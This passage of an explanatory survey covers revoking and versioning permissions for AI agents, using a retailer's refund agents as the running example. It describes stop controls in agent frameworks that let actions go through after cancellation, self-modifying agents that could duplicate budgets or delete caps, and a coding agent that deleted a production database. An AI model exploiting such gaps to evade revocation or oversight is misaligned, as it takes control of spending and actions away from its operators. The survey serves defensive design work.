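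None of the 120 simulation runs exceeded the predicted limits. This confirms the arithmetic under Parakhin's assumptions, which include that the permission server's records are always right and that agents don't choose their remaining actions to do the most harm. The simulations involved at most ten agents.

The limit also applies to each token separately. If a refund agent and three sub-agents each hold a 10-use token, they can perform 40 actions between them. The limit also restricts only the number of actions, not their effects. Ten refunds cost the retailer at most $5,000, but Parakhin's own example of the danger is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database. An agent can do that with one command, so a 10-use limit would not prevent it.

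### Who keeps the count, and what it costs

In the simulation, each agent counts its own uses of a token and asks for a new token when no uses are left. A hijacked agent might not do this, so the retailer's payment service should keep the count. The service's servers must share that count, or an attacker could present one token to several of them at once.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a ledger that could determine whether an action can still go ahead after its permission is revoked. Each permitted use is "issued" at first, "prepared" when the service is about to act, and "committed" once the tool returns a receipt. The ledger puts revocations and preparations into a single order, so a revocation stops the action only if it comes before the preparation. Otherwise the action goes ahead, and after a crash the service resumes it under the same identifying key so that it doesn't,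 for example, pay a customer twice.

Checking more often adds to the agent's work. If a renewal takes as long as one action, the increase is 2 per cent when n is 50 and 10 per cent when n is 10. The refund agents can easily handle this. With 10-use tokens, the 20 copies make two checks a minute between them, and checking before every refund would raise that to only 20 a minute. An agent that makes 100 calls a second would need 100 checks a second to check before every call, so the trade-off mainly concerns fast agents.

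Frequent checks also make agents depend more on the permission server. If it breaks down, copies with 10-use tokens stop within ten minutes, but copies with new 60-minute tokens can work for an hour. If a person has to approve each renewal, too many requests can weaken the control. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that too many requests tire people out and lead them to tell the system to remember their approval.

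### Work that no longer needs the token

Revoking a token stops only the actions that depend on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller does everything it can to stop an agent, but the agent's work still takes effect.

Suppose the retailer's consumer and business departments share a payment worker, an agent that carries out refunds for both. Each department gives the worker its own permission, which Zhu and Wang call an authorisation root. Before 10:00, a consumer refund agent reserves $400 with the payment provider and queues a message telling the worker to pay it. At 10:00 the retailer shuts down consumer refunds. The task system confirms the cancellation, the permission server confirms that it has revoked the refund agent's token, and the refund agent's process ends. The worker then reads the message and pays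 the $400.

All three signals were accurate. But each covered only part of the work:

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| The task system confirms the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Sub-tasks, prepared payments and messages already sent |
| The permission server confirms the revocation | It no longer accepts that token | Other tokens derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |
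| The process ends | That process has stopped | Remote tasks, queued messages and scheduled jobs |
| One provider reports no open work | Its own part is finished | A message on its way from another provider |

The first gap is in the design of two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. In both, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to fulfil. A stronger guarantee would be hard to make, because the remote action may already be past its commit point.

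The retailer could delete everything that received work from the consumer department, including the shared worker, but this would also stop legitimate business refunds. If it keeps the worker, the worker may use the business department's permission to finish the consumer refund, which that permission never covered.

### How to establish that a permission has ended

Zhu and Wang call their goal authorisation quiescence. A revoked permission is quiescent when nothing can take a new protected action under it and the records account for every relevant action that got through earlier. Their procedure would work like this for the consumer department's permission, assuming it is at epoch 4:

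1. **The cut.** The permission server permanently retires epoch 4. From then on it issues no tokens under that epoch and lets no agent pass the permission on. It also freezes a list of the services the work could reach and a list of the messages already sent under epoch 4.
2. **The fences.** Each service that can carry out a payment installs a fence, which is a rule that rejects any further request under epoch 4.
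3. **The accounts.** Each service reports what became of its open jobs, its accepted payments and the messages it sent or received.
4. **The transfer of shared work.** The worker may finish a job only if the business department's permission independently covers it. The worker must obtain a new decision under that permission and switch to it in a single step, without enlarging the job.
5. **The verdict.** A separate verifier checks the reports against the frozen lists.

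Revoking an agent's permission doesn't stop payments by itself, because agents already have tokens and services already have jobs. Suppose the retailer revokes permission at 10:00:00, and at 10:00:05 the payment provider installs a fence that blocks any later refunds from the agent. A refund the provider accepts at 10:00:03 still goes ahead, but the provider must issue a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before the fence. It rejects a refund that arrives at 10:00:07. The provider needs only the order of events in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the permission server's.

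Every message has to be accounted for individually. Each has a unique number, one record that it was sent, and one record of whether a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing totals can miss errors because one lost message and one duplicate cancel out. Asking each service whether its queue is empty can also miss a message, because one service can correctly report an empty outbox just before sending it, and another can correctly report an empty inbox just before it arrives.

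Some jobs need permission from both departments and must end when the consumer department's permission ends, even if the business department's permission remains. Zhu and Wang therefore record which combinations of permissions would be sufficient for each job and which combination the job is using.

The verifier can return three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service on the list has a fence, and the records account for every job, payment and message.
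- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows something still open, such as a message that nobody has processed.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing proves that work is still open.

A timeout never counts as success. If the payment provider doesn't answer for a day, the verdict remains indeterminate, because a provider with a payment still pending can look the same from outside as one with nothing left to do.

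The guarantee depends on a complete list of services, honest reports, and a fence in front of every protected action. If an outside bank offers no fence and no way to query pending payments, it can never contribute to a quiescent verdict, so the retailer would have to put its own fence in front of the bank.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a small program that runs on one computer and contacts no real payment provider, task service or permission server. All 17 of their test cases produced the expected result. The most useful cases compared how three versions of the system handled the same late action. The version with only a cancellation accepted the action in both cases, and the version with a cut but no fence also accepted it. The version with a cut and a fence rejected the action in both cases, and rejected it again after a restart and when a second process began with outdated records.

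They also wrote a separate checker, which agreed with all 17 results. It then rejected all 44 logs that they had falsified, even though they had recalculated the checksums so that the changes could be detected only from the contents. These tests support the program's logic but don't establish that real providers could supply the fences and records it needs.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

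Most developers use a framework to run their agents, and an operator who wants to stop an agent may try the framework's cancel button first. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls of six open-source frameworks with small programs that logged exactly when an action took effect. The programs used no language model, so a model's behaviour couldn't affect the results.

| Framework | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | What happened at the time limit? |
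|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | The action took effect afterwards |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | The action took effect afterwards |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No late action |
| CrewAI | Yes | The timeout error appeared only after the action had taken effect |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | The action took effect afterwards |

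In the five Python frameworks, cancellation failed when the tool ran on a separate thread, as a tool waiting for a bank's response might. The framework reported that the run was cancelled, but the tool still finished. Three of these frameworks cancelled the tool successfully when Khan wrote it as an asynchronous function, which Python can interrupt. So an operator can't tell whether the cancel button works without knowing how each tool is programmed.

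The time limits differed more. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. OpenAI's toolkit didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This is a good solution because the developer finds out about the limitation while writing the program instead of during an emergency.

Approval controls had a related flaw. Suppose an agent proposes a $400 refund that needs a manager's approval and, at the same time, an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the e-mail, so the customer is promised the money even if the manager rejects the refund. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had this flaw. CrewAI asks for a review only after the action, so the test did not apply to it.

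Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out which actions take effect while an approval is pending. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request did. None of the 363 that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. Both LangGraph versions also had a separate fault that repeated any action a step performed before asking for approval. The framework restarted the whole step after the approval, so a refund issued before the request would go out twice.

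The approval failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models in control, or about 18 per cent. Whenever a model proposed the dangerous combination of actions, the framework allowed the second action. How often models propose it depends on the model and the task. In a separate test of ten tasks designed to give them the opportunity, GPT-4o proposed it 14 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time. Newer models have since superseded both. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. The 18 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict how often a deployed agent would fail, but a retailer shouldn't rely on models always making changes one at a time.

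### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that must admit every action before the action takes effect. While an approval is pending, SoundGate holds the run's actions, and it cancels them if the manager says no. It performs a repeated request only once, and after a cancellation it admits nothing more from that run. In Khan's tests, it blocked all the measured failures on all six frameworks and still released approved actions, taking about a millisecond per action.

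The repair works only if every action with an outside effect goes through the gate. Khan can use the operating system to enforce this for network traffic. A tool that writes to a shared folder or passes data to another program on the same machine could still bypass the gate unless the developer blocks those routes.

This is one of Zhu and Wang's fences, placed in front of a single run. If refunds pass through three companies, the retailer needs a fence at each company and a way to account for the messages between them.

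Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long tasks that can survive crashes. It didn't repeat completed actions but otherwise had the same weaknesses, and its documentation describes the ones involving cancellation and time limits. Having tools regularly signal that they are still running may be a remedy. A tool that sent Temporal these signals received the cancellation and stopped before acting, while an otherwise identical tool that sent none went ahead with the action.

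### Permissions that lapse without a heartbeat

A refund agent may give part of its work to sub-agents, which may have sub-agents of their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the retailer could stop a supervising agent and leave its sub-agents running unsupervised. These sub-agents can be hard to find because some kinds of token let an agent make a token with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the permission server, so the server has no record of the new token. The OpenID Foundation's paper calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved".

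One answer is for every token to include a reference to the token it came from. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that the service trace this chain back to the first token and refuse the request if any link has been revoked. The service then needs current information about every link, so it loses the speed of checking tokens offline.

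Heartbeat credentials avoid the search because they lapse when a regular renewal signal stops. The permission server or the supervising agent sends this signal. If each sub-agent's credential depends on its supervisor's signal, the retailer can stop a whole chain of agents by ending the signal at the top. As with any permission that expires unless renewed, an attacker can't prolong a heartbeat credential by blocking messages.

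Parakhin's speed-times-lifetime limit still applies, but the lifetime is much shorter. If the signal comes every minute and a credential lapses after two minutes without one, each of the 20 copies can pay two more refunds, or 40 in total, worth $20,000. A two-minute fault in the signal would also stop the refund desk. In a chain where each level waits two minutes before it stops signalling to the level below, a sub-agent three levels down may keep its permission for six minutes or more.

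Zhu and Wang point out that a lapsed credential blocks only one way for an agent to act. It doesn't stop a payment that a provider has already accepted, or a scheduled job that never checks the credential again.

### When an agent has permission from two sources

A sub-agent may also have more than one supervisor, like the payment worker with its two departments. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ask who should lose permission when the retailer withdraws one link in such a network.

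Suppose the complaints agent and the returns agent both delegate to the payment worker, which delegates to an agent that sends receipts. The retailer withdraws the link from the complaints agent to the worker. A simple system follows the link downwards and revokes everything it finds, so the worker and the receipts agent both stop. But the returns agent still authorises the worker, and through it the receipts agent. VERA revokes only agents that have no other valid route back to an original permission. If G is the network and e is the withdrawn link, these are

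reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where reach means all the agents that have at least one valid route. In the example, the difference is empty and both agents carry on.

The opposite mistake, missing an agent, can happen when the chain crosses into another company. If a courier firm runs the receipts agent, the retailer's records may not include it, and a revocation that follows only those records won't reach it. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to revoke permission across organisations during a task.

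Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and withdrew individual links. In 320 cases the agent at the end of the link had another valid route. VERA preserved all 320, and simple downward revocation preserved none. A revocation confined to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases whose effects crossed a boundary. The workflows were fixed and the repeated runs weren't independent, so these results don't show how often real companies would have the problem. But shared agents are not unusual, since 31 of the 47 agent networks that the researchers extracted from open-source programs had at least one agent with several supervisors.

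A system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately can get the combined effect wrong, even if each calculation is correct. If the retailer withdraws the complaints link and the returns link at the same time, each calculation finds that the worker has another route, so the worker wrongly keeps its permission. The system has to remove both links before it looks for routes. In random networks, adding up separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost permission in about 21 per cent of nearly 40,000 combinations. The mistake would be most likely in an emergency, when the retailer withdraws many links at once.

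VERA assumes that one valid route is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for a rule that requires two departments to agree. It is also the wrong tool when an attacker controls the payment worker, because the worker's remaining permission from the returns agent is then just as dangerous. Liu and colleagues accept that the retailer should revoke such an agent completely.

VERA and heartbeats solve different problems, and the retailer could use them together. VERA determines which agents should lose permission, but not how quickly the revocation reaches them. Liu and colleagues account for this delay by adding it to the token lifetime before multiplying by the agent's speed. With 60-minute tokens and a five-minute delay, each copy could pay up to 65 refunds after the revocation, or 1,300 across the fleet.

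### What revocation can't undo

None of these methods recovers money that has already been paid out. Zhu and Wang's quiescent verdict means that the old permission can't cause any new payment, but the verdict can be correct even if a hundred false refunds went through just before the provider installed the fence. The retailer can use the receipts to identify the relevant payments that the provider accepted before then, so staff know where to start recovering money.

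Recovering money is a new action and needs its own permission. The retailer has just revoked the refund agents' authority, so it needs another agent or a staff member who can ask the bank to reverse a payment. If it gives that job to the payment worker, it should issue the worker a separate permission that covers only reversals.

Parakhin notes that revocation doesn't erase what an agent has read either. As with the patient's record in AgentCore, the retailer has to clear the agent's context too.

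## Proposed designs for versioned agent policies

Revoking a permission safely requires a way to mark it as out of date and a component that checks the mark before an action takes effect. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, includes both in a reference model called AAM/5C. Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, wrote the model for large organisations that want agents to run parts of their computer systems. AAM/5C is only a design. Its figures for speed and reliability are targets, and the book contains no measurements.

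### Five keys and five checks

In AAM/5C, an agent can propose an action but not approve it. Suppose a copy of the refund agent proposes to pay $40. A decision service, which applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same input, compares the proposal with the signed policy and signs its decision. If it approves, a separate issuing service creates a token for that one refund. The enforcement point in front of the payment service checks the token. Goujon aims to complete these steps within half a second for 95 per cent of requests. The token should work only once and last between 300 and 800 milliseconds.

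The decision service may use what an agent reports about itself only to make its decisions stricter. In Goujon's example, a sales agent that wants to offer a discount scores its own plan. A low score reduces the largest permitted discount, but a high score doesn't increase it.

Goujon requires a different holder for each of five signing keys. The last column of the table shows what a thief could do with each key alone.

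| What the key signs | Holder | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policy authority | Sign a false policy, unless other software also checks the human approvers' signatures |
| Decisions on proposed actions | Decision service | Approve a forbidden refund and obtain a token for it |
| Tokens and advance permissions | Issuing service | Possibly repeat an approved refund, but not approve a new one |
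| Logs | Logging service | Falsify the record |
| Facts used in decisions | Proof service | Vouch for false facts, such as a purchase that never took place |

An attacker who steals the issuing key gains little because the enforcement point also checks the decision service's signature. The decision service is the weak spot, and Goujon acknowledges that an attacker who takes it over can alone widen what agents may do. He keeps the log key separate because someone who could sign both policies and logs could authorise a payment and then erase it from the record. These protections depend on how the holders store their keys, which the book doesn't specify.

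Before each refund, the enforcement point checks that:

1. the signatures on the token and on the decision behind it are genuine;
2. the policy and the keys belong to an epoch it still accepts;
3. the token names exactly this refund, and the signed decision covers it;
4. the token hasn't expired and nobody has used it before;
5. the agent is not in quarantine.

The enforcement point refuses the refund if any check fails or if it can't record the refund in the log before passing it on.

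Goujon proposes detecting actions that bypass the enforcement point by comparing its log with the payment system's own records. A payment that appears in those records but not in the log bypassed the enforcement point. He also treats a refusal rate of zero as a warning that the checks may not be working.

Revocation depends on the epochs. Each new policy or key raises its epoch counter by one, and every enforcement point stores the lowest epoch it will accept. Suppose the retailer uses each policy's version number as its epoch. Once the retailer raises the minimum policy epoch to 8, a permission issued under version 7 fails, even if its signature is genuine and it hasn't expired. This matters much more for longer-lasting permissions than for tokens that last less than a second.

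### Advance permissions for outages

If the decision service breaks down, agents can't get new tokens, and even harmless work stops. AAM/5C therefore includes what Goujon calls a pre-authorised capability envelope, which the decision service approves and the issuing service signs in advance. The envelope lists the permitted kinds of action, the systems they may affect and a quota, and it expires after a short time. The enforcement point can check it without contacting either service. For example, the retailer could let each copy of the refund agent look up 100 orders in the next hour.

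Goujon restricts envelopes to actions of low or moderate criticality. High-criticality actions, such as those with a financial effect, always need a fresh decision, and irreversible actions also need a person's approval. If the retailer applied this strictly, its refund desk would stop whenever the decision service failed. It could instead classify refunds of up to $50 as moderate and give each copy an envelope for ten of them. Like a limit on token use, this quota would cap what the 20 copies could pay during an outage, at 200 refunds worth at most $10,000.

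An envelope that lasts an hour gives an attacker a reason to block its revocation. AAM/5C limits this danger by setting a maximum age for revocation data. An enforcement point with older data refuses every action until it receives an update. Goujon gives no figure for the limit, but if it were five minutes, an attacker who blocked a revocation would get at most five more refunds from each copy at the normal rate, or $5,000 from all 20. TUF's expiry dates limit a freeze attack in a similar way, but AAM/5C also requires the enforcement point to refuse actions once the limit has passed.

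The age limit also makes envelopes less useful. If a single network fault cuts off both the decision service and the revocation data, the copies must stop after five minutes, however long their envelopes last. Goujon therefore wants the revocation list to be more reliable than the decision service.

### Recovering from a stolen signing key

AAM/5C has a four-step procedure for a compromised key. Suppose a thief copies the policy key at 10:00 and the retailer finds out at 10:20. The stolen key belongs to key epoch 3.

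1. The retailer revokes key epoch 3 and raises the minimum key epoch to 4 at every enforcement point.
2. It signs the genuine version 8 again with a new key, under key epoch 4.
3. It cancels all tokens and envelopes tied to key epoch 3.
4. It uses the signed logs to re-examine every action since 10:00. The 20 copies could have made 400 refunds in that time, and any over $50 broke the genuine policy.

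According to Goujon, the time the new minimum takes to reach every enforcement point is critical, and pilot projects should measure it. An enforcement point that the update can't reach keeps accepting the old key until its own revocation data becomes too old.

Refunds stop between the first two steps because the new minimum rules out both the retailer's policy and the thief's. If the new signature takes ten minutes, 200 customers have to wait. That delay is acceptable while a thief can write policies. When the retailer is only correcting a mistake, it can avoid the gap by releasing the new policy before revoking the old one, as Goujon does when undoing a faulty policy.

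### Two signatures to loosen, one person to tighten

AAM/5C treats changes that give agents more freedom differently from changes that give them less. To raise a cap, allow a new kind of action or create an envelope, a policy engineer drafts the change and two other people sign it. They are the Intent Architect, who sets the agents' goals and limits, and the Policy Auditor, who checks policies and may not write any in the same area. The policy authority then signs the result and publishes it under a new epoch.

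Either approver can tighten the rules alone by lowering a cap, removing a permitted action or revoking an envelope. The change takes effect at once, and the others learn of it afterwards. This works well in the original fraud case, because the retailer could lower the cap to $50 without waiting for a second signer.

It isn't always obvious whether a change is a tightening. Lowering a limit can let an agent spend more if the change resets a running total, as in AgentCore's sessions. Goujon avoids many such cases by restricting the fast procedure to controls already in the signed policy. An approver can lower the cap but can't write a new rule. The engineer later turns the change into an ordinary policy, which both approvers sign.

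Two signatures don't help if the signers collude, and Goujon lists an insider who signs a malicious policy among the threats his technical measures don't strongly defend against.

### Bringing back the $500 cap

Suppose the fraud turns out to have involved only one product, which the retailer has now withdrawn. The $50 cap is turning away honest customers, so the retailer wants to restore version 7's rules.

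It can't simply reinstall the old file, because its enforcement points accept nothing below epoch 8. It could lower the minimum to 7, but that would also revive every unexpired permission from that epoch, including any that the fraudsters obtained before the cap fell. AAM/5C forbids this and requires a new issue of the old text:

1. The policy engineer copies version 7's rules into a new policy, version 9.
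2. Both approvers sign it, because raising the cap is a loosening.
3. The policy authority publishes it under epoch 9, and the decision service starts using it.
4. The retailer revokes the tokens and envelopes issued under version 8 and raises the minimum epoch to 9.

A saved $500 permission from version 7 still fails, and a new one from version 9 passes, although versions 7 and 9 contain the same rules. The retailer should also have the agents reconsider the claims that version 8 refused.

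Version 8's permissions may need to be revoked even though they allow smaller refunds, because version 8 might also have allowed something new. For example, if it let agents offer $200 in store credit to customers whose claims exceeded the cap, envelopes for store credit could remain valid after the policy that justified them had ended.

Copying the old text can also remove newer protections. If version 8 also blocked payments to a bank account that the fraudsters had used, copying version 7, which has no such rule, would unblock the account. The approvers need to see everything that changes between versions 8 and 9, which may include more than the cap.

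One person lowered the cap immediately, but raising it again requires two people. Goujon also proposes a minimum interval between changes that loosen constraints, so that agents don't alternate between incompatible rules. He borrows this idea from control theory and suggests a starting range of 30 seconds to five minutes for finance.

### When refusing does harm

Goujon lets one person tighten the rules, arguing that a refusal "creates no new security risk". His choice mostly makes sense for refunds, because the retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused but may never recover money it paid out under a wrongly raised cap.

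But some attackers want the service to stop. An attacker who hijacked one approver's account could cut the refund cap to zero, and the retailer would need two people to restore it. If he kept control of the account, he could immediately cut it again, since the minimum interval applies only to loosening. He could demand a ransom or time the attack for the busiest week of the year. Staff under pressure from angry customers might also start paying refunds by hand, without any of the checks.

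A refusal can itself create a security risk. In another of Goujon's examples, researchers publish a critical flaw in software that a payment service uses. An agent proposes to isolate the affected part, and the other components authorise and carry this out within a minute. If someone has withdrawn permission for that action, the service stays open to attack. Inaction can also hurt people, such as when a hospital's agent can no longer pass on an urgent test result. Goujon excludes aircraft controls, nuclear controls and implanted medical devices from the model because they need certified software with precise timing. He does not exclude healthcare in general, and plans a pilot there.

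The best response is to keep the fast procedure but limit what it can do. Since an approver can use only the controls in the signed policy, the retailer decides in advance what one person can do alone. It might let one approver lower the cap to $50 indefinitely but stop refunds for only 30 minutes. After that, the cap would return to $50 unless the other approver had confirmed the stop. The same account could not order another stop until someone had reviewed the first. The policy could also protect certain actions, such as isolating a server or reversing a payment, from the fast procedure.

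The $50 cap itself should not expire in this way. If it did, an attacker could restore the $500 cap by preventing the second approver from answering.

Goujon counts wrongful refusals and sets a general target of refusing fewer than 0.5 per cent of legitimate actions. The retailer's agents make 28,800 refunds a day, so the system could deny refunds to up to 144 honest customers a day and still meet the target.

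### A thief who raises the minimum

Because epochs only rise, a thief who can sign a minimum policy epoch of 1,000,000 could stop the refund desk. The enforcement points would reject version 9 and every other genuine policy, much as in a fast-forward attack. The retailer can't lower the minimum without reviving old permissions. It could publish a version 1,000,001, but the thief could raise the minimum again. If he chose the largest number the software can store, the retailer couldn't publish a higher version.

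Goujon's procedure for a stolen key doesn't specify who signs a new minimum, so the retailer has to decide. None of the five service keys should be authorized to sign one. TUF's treatment of its root role suggests that it would be safer to require two people to sign with keys they keep offline.

The retailer can also limit how far the minimum can be raised. An enforcement point could accept a new minimum only if it already has a valid policy with an epoch at least that high. While version 9 is the newest policy, a thief who could sign minimums could raise the minimum only to 9. He could make older permissions lapse early, but the refund desk would keep working. This limit fails if he can also sign a false policy numbered 1,000,000, so the enforcement points would have to check the two approvers' signatures as well as the policy authority's.

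This limit conflicts with the procedure for a stolen key, which raises the minimum before the replacement is ready. The retailer can solve this by pausing the agents first. AAM/5C includes an emergency stop that works independently of the authorisation services. Once the newly signed policy arrives, the retailer can raise the minimum and end the pause.

If a thief gets past these defences, the retailer needs a way to restart the count without reviving old permissions. It could number epochs within a series and let only the offline keyholders begin a new series. The enforcement points would compare the series first and the epoch second, so epoch 1 of series 2 would outrank epoch 1,000,000 of series 1, and permissions from series 1 would remain invalid. TUF achieves a similar result by deleting stored version numbers when the keys used to sign them change.

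### Authority that returns with a copy or a backup

An epoch shows which policy a permission came from, but not how much of the permission an agent has already used. Suppose one copy of the refund agent may pay out $10,000 a day and has already paid $9,000. If the retailer duplicates it to handle a rush and the duplicate receives the same permission, the duplicate can pay out another $10,000, even though its policy is up to date. Restoring the agent from that morning's backup, also with an up-to-date policy, causes a similar problem because the backup has no record of the $9,000.

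*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in agents that can rewrite their own programs. Such an agent may create several variants of itself, keep the best ones and later return to an earlier version. In the paper's basic example, an agent allowed to spend 100 units creates two variants. A system that checks them separately approves both because each stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200.

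One proposed design uses a ledger that the agents can't change. The ledger gives every version of an agent a new number when it starts, even if its program is identical to an earlier version's, and records which version it came from. Every protected action, such as a payment, has to go through a component that checks the ledger.

| Event | What the ledger does |
|---|---|
| A new version replaces an old one | Transfers the authority in one step, so that the two can never act at the same time |
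| One version splits into several | Stops the original and divides its unspent authority among the new versions |
| Someone revokes a version's authority | Refuses new protected actions by that version and all its descendants, including any that were offline |
| Someone restores an earlier program | Treats it as a new version that needs a new approval, and keeps all past spending on record |
| An outside authority issues a new grant | Requires all the old versions to have stopped, and keeps the overall ceiling in force |

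For a budget, the ledger maintains the condition

S + r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ B,

where B is the original grant, S is everything that past and present versions have spent, and each r is what one active version may still spend. In the retailer's case, B is $10,000 and S is $9,000. If it splits the agent in two, the new copies have $1,000 to share. Restoring the morning's program doesn't change S.

An agent can't approve its own successor. Approval must come from someone who is not under the same control as whoever proposed the change, so an agent can't get around the rule by creating three reviewing accounts.

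Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, 14 that the ledger should permit and 18 that it should refuse, and their prototype got all of them right. They compared it with simplified versions of other methods. Checking each new version separately against its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 cases, but missed the duplicated budget. Refusing any agent whose program had changed stopped all 18 violations, but also blocked all 14 legitimate changes.

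In another test, after one version had used 90 of 100 budget units, its successor could use only the remaining ten. Zhu and Wang also crashed the prototype at 16 different points during a replacement. It restarted with only the old version active after 12 of these crashes, and with only the new one active after the other four.

They then connected the prototype to two public systems for agents that change themselves, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, they produced one altered agent and transferred authority to it, and the prototype then refused further actions by the old one. These tests show that the method can work with existing software, but they don't cover a long period in which agents repeatedly change themselves. The prototype also doesn't verify the identity of whoever sends it a command.

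In the prototype, only one active version can hold each kind of permission, so the retailer could not give two copies a general permission to pay refunds. It would have to give them separate permissions, perhaps by region, which would be awkward. The paper's mathematical model allows several holders if the ledger counts them.

The ledger must also remain intact through the repairs it is meant to control. If a technician restores it from the same backup as the agents, the record of the $9,000 already spent is lost. The retailer should therefore keep the ledger on a separate system and compare it with the payment service's records after any failure.

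### A replacement check outside the agent's program

Developers have a financial reason to let agents change their own software. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent edits its own harness while it works, for example by writing a tool for a task it keeps repeating. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications, this cut model costs by 61 per cent on new tasks and left the success rate unchanged at 96.9 per cent.

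An agent that can edit its harness might break it or remove a limit. Exo therefore divides the software in two. The agent can change the part that chooses its tools and assembles its instructions, but not the part that stores its history, holds its credentials and decides whether a new version takes effect. When the agent requests a replacement, a component called the guardian builds and checks the new program. If the check fails, the old program stays in place.

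The agent can add to its history but can't delete anything, so evidence of a failed change survives. Exo can also restore an earlier program without rolling back the agent's data. This would help with the retailer's backup problem, because the retailer could return to yesterday's program and keep today's spending record.

By default, however, the guardian checks only that the new program builds successfully. If the retailer had put the $50 cap in the editable part, an agent could delete it and the program would still build, so the cap has to stay outside that part. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that future guardians could test a new program in a copy of its working environment or ask a person to approve it. Their experiments measured cost and task success but did not test whether the guardian stops harmful changes.

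### Comparing decisions before release

Testing what a new version would decide is more informative than testing whether it runs. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes such a test for policies. VeriWeave is an enforcement system that allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Before releasing a new policy, an organisation can run a fixed set of cases under both the old policy and the new one, then examine every case where the decision changes.

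The retailer could have used this on version 8. The table shows three test claims under version 7, version 8 as the fraud department intended it, and version 8 with the mistyped $5,000 cap.

| Claim | Version 7, $500 cap | Version 8, $50 cap | Version 8, mistyped $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $400 | Allowed | Newly denied | Allowed |
| $3,000 | Denied | Denied | Newly allowed |

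A change meant to tighten the policy should never allow anything new. If the comparison finds any newly allowed case, the retailer can block the one-person procedure and require both signatures. The approvers would also see the $3,000 claim, which is harder to overlook than two extra zeros in a file.

The comparison would also help with version 9, which should allow claims between $50 and $500 that version 8 did not. If the comparison shows that version 9 also newly allows a payment to the fraudsters' bank account, the approvers will know that reusing the old text removed the block. This works only if one of the test cases involves that account, so the retailer should add a test case whenever it adds a rule.

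Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 60,000 artificial cases, some of which involved policies that changed over time. The full system never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent for review. When the researchers removed the part that applies the policy version in force at the relevant time, the system wrongly allowed 6.65 per cent of cases. None of those errors came from the simulated attacks, although some attacks tried to invoke an older policy. The result supports tracking versions during ordinary changes, but doesn't show that version tracking is what stops rollback attacks. The researchers also based the correct answers on the same kinds of rules that VeriWeave enforces, which favours it.

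In a separate test, two people independently assessed 150 constructed cases and agreed on every one. VeriWeave allowed none of the actions they would have stopped, but it requested human review for 30 of the 80 they would have allowed. At that rate, a retailer would need a large review team.

None of these experiments measured how many faulty policies the comparison would catch before release. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot access the signing keys or the policy store. The comparison can expose an employee's mistake, but an attacker who stole the policy key could skip it unless the enforcement points require signed proof that it took place.
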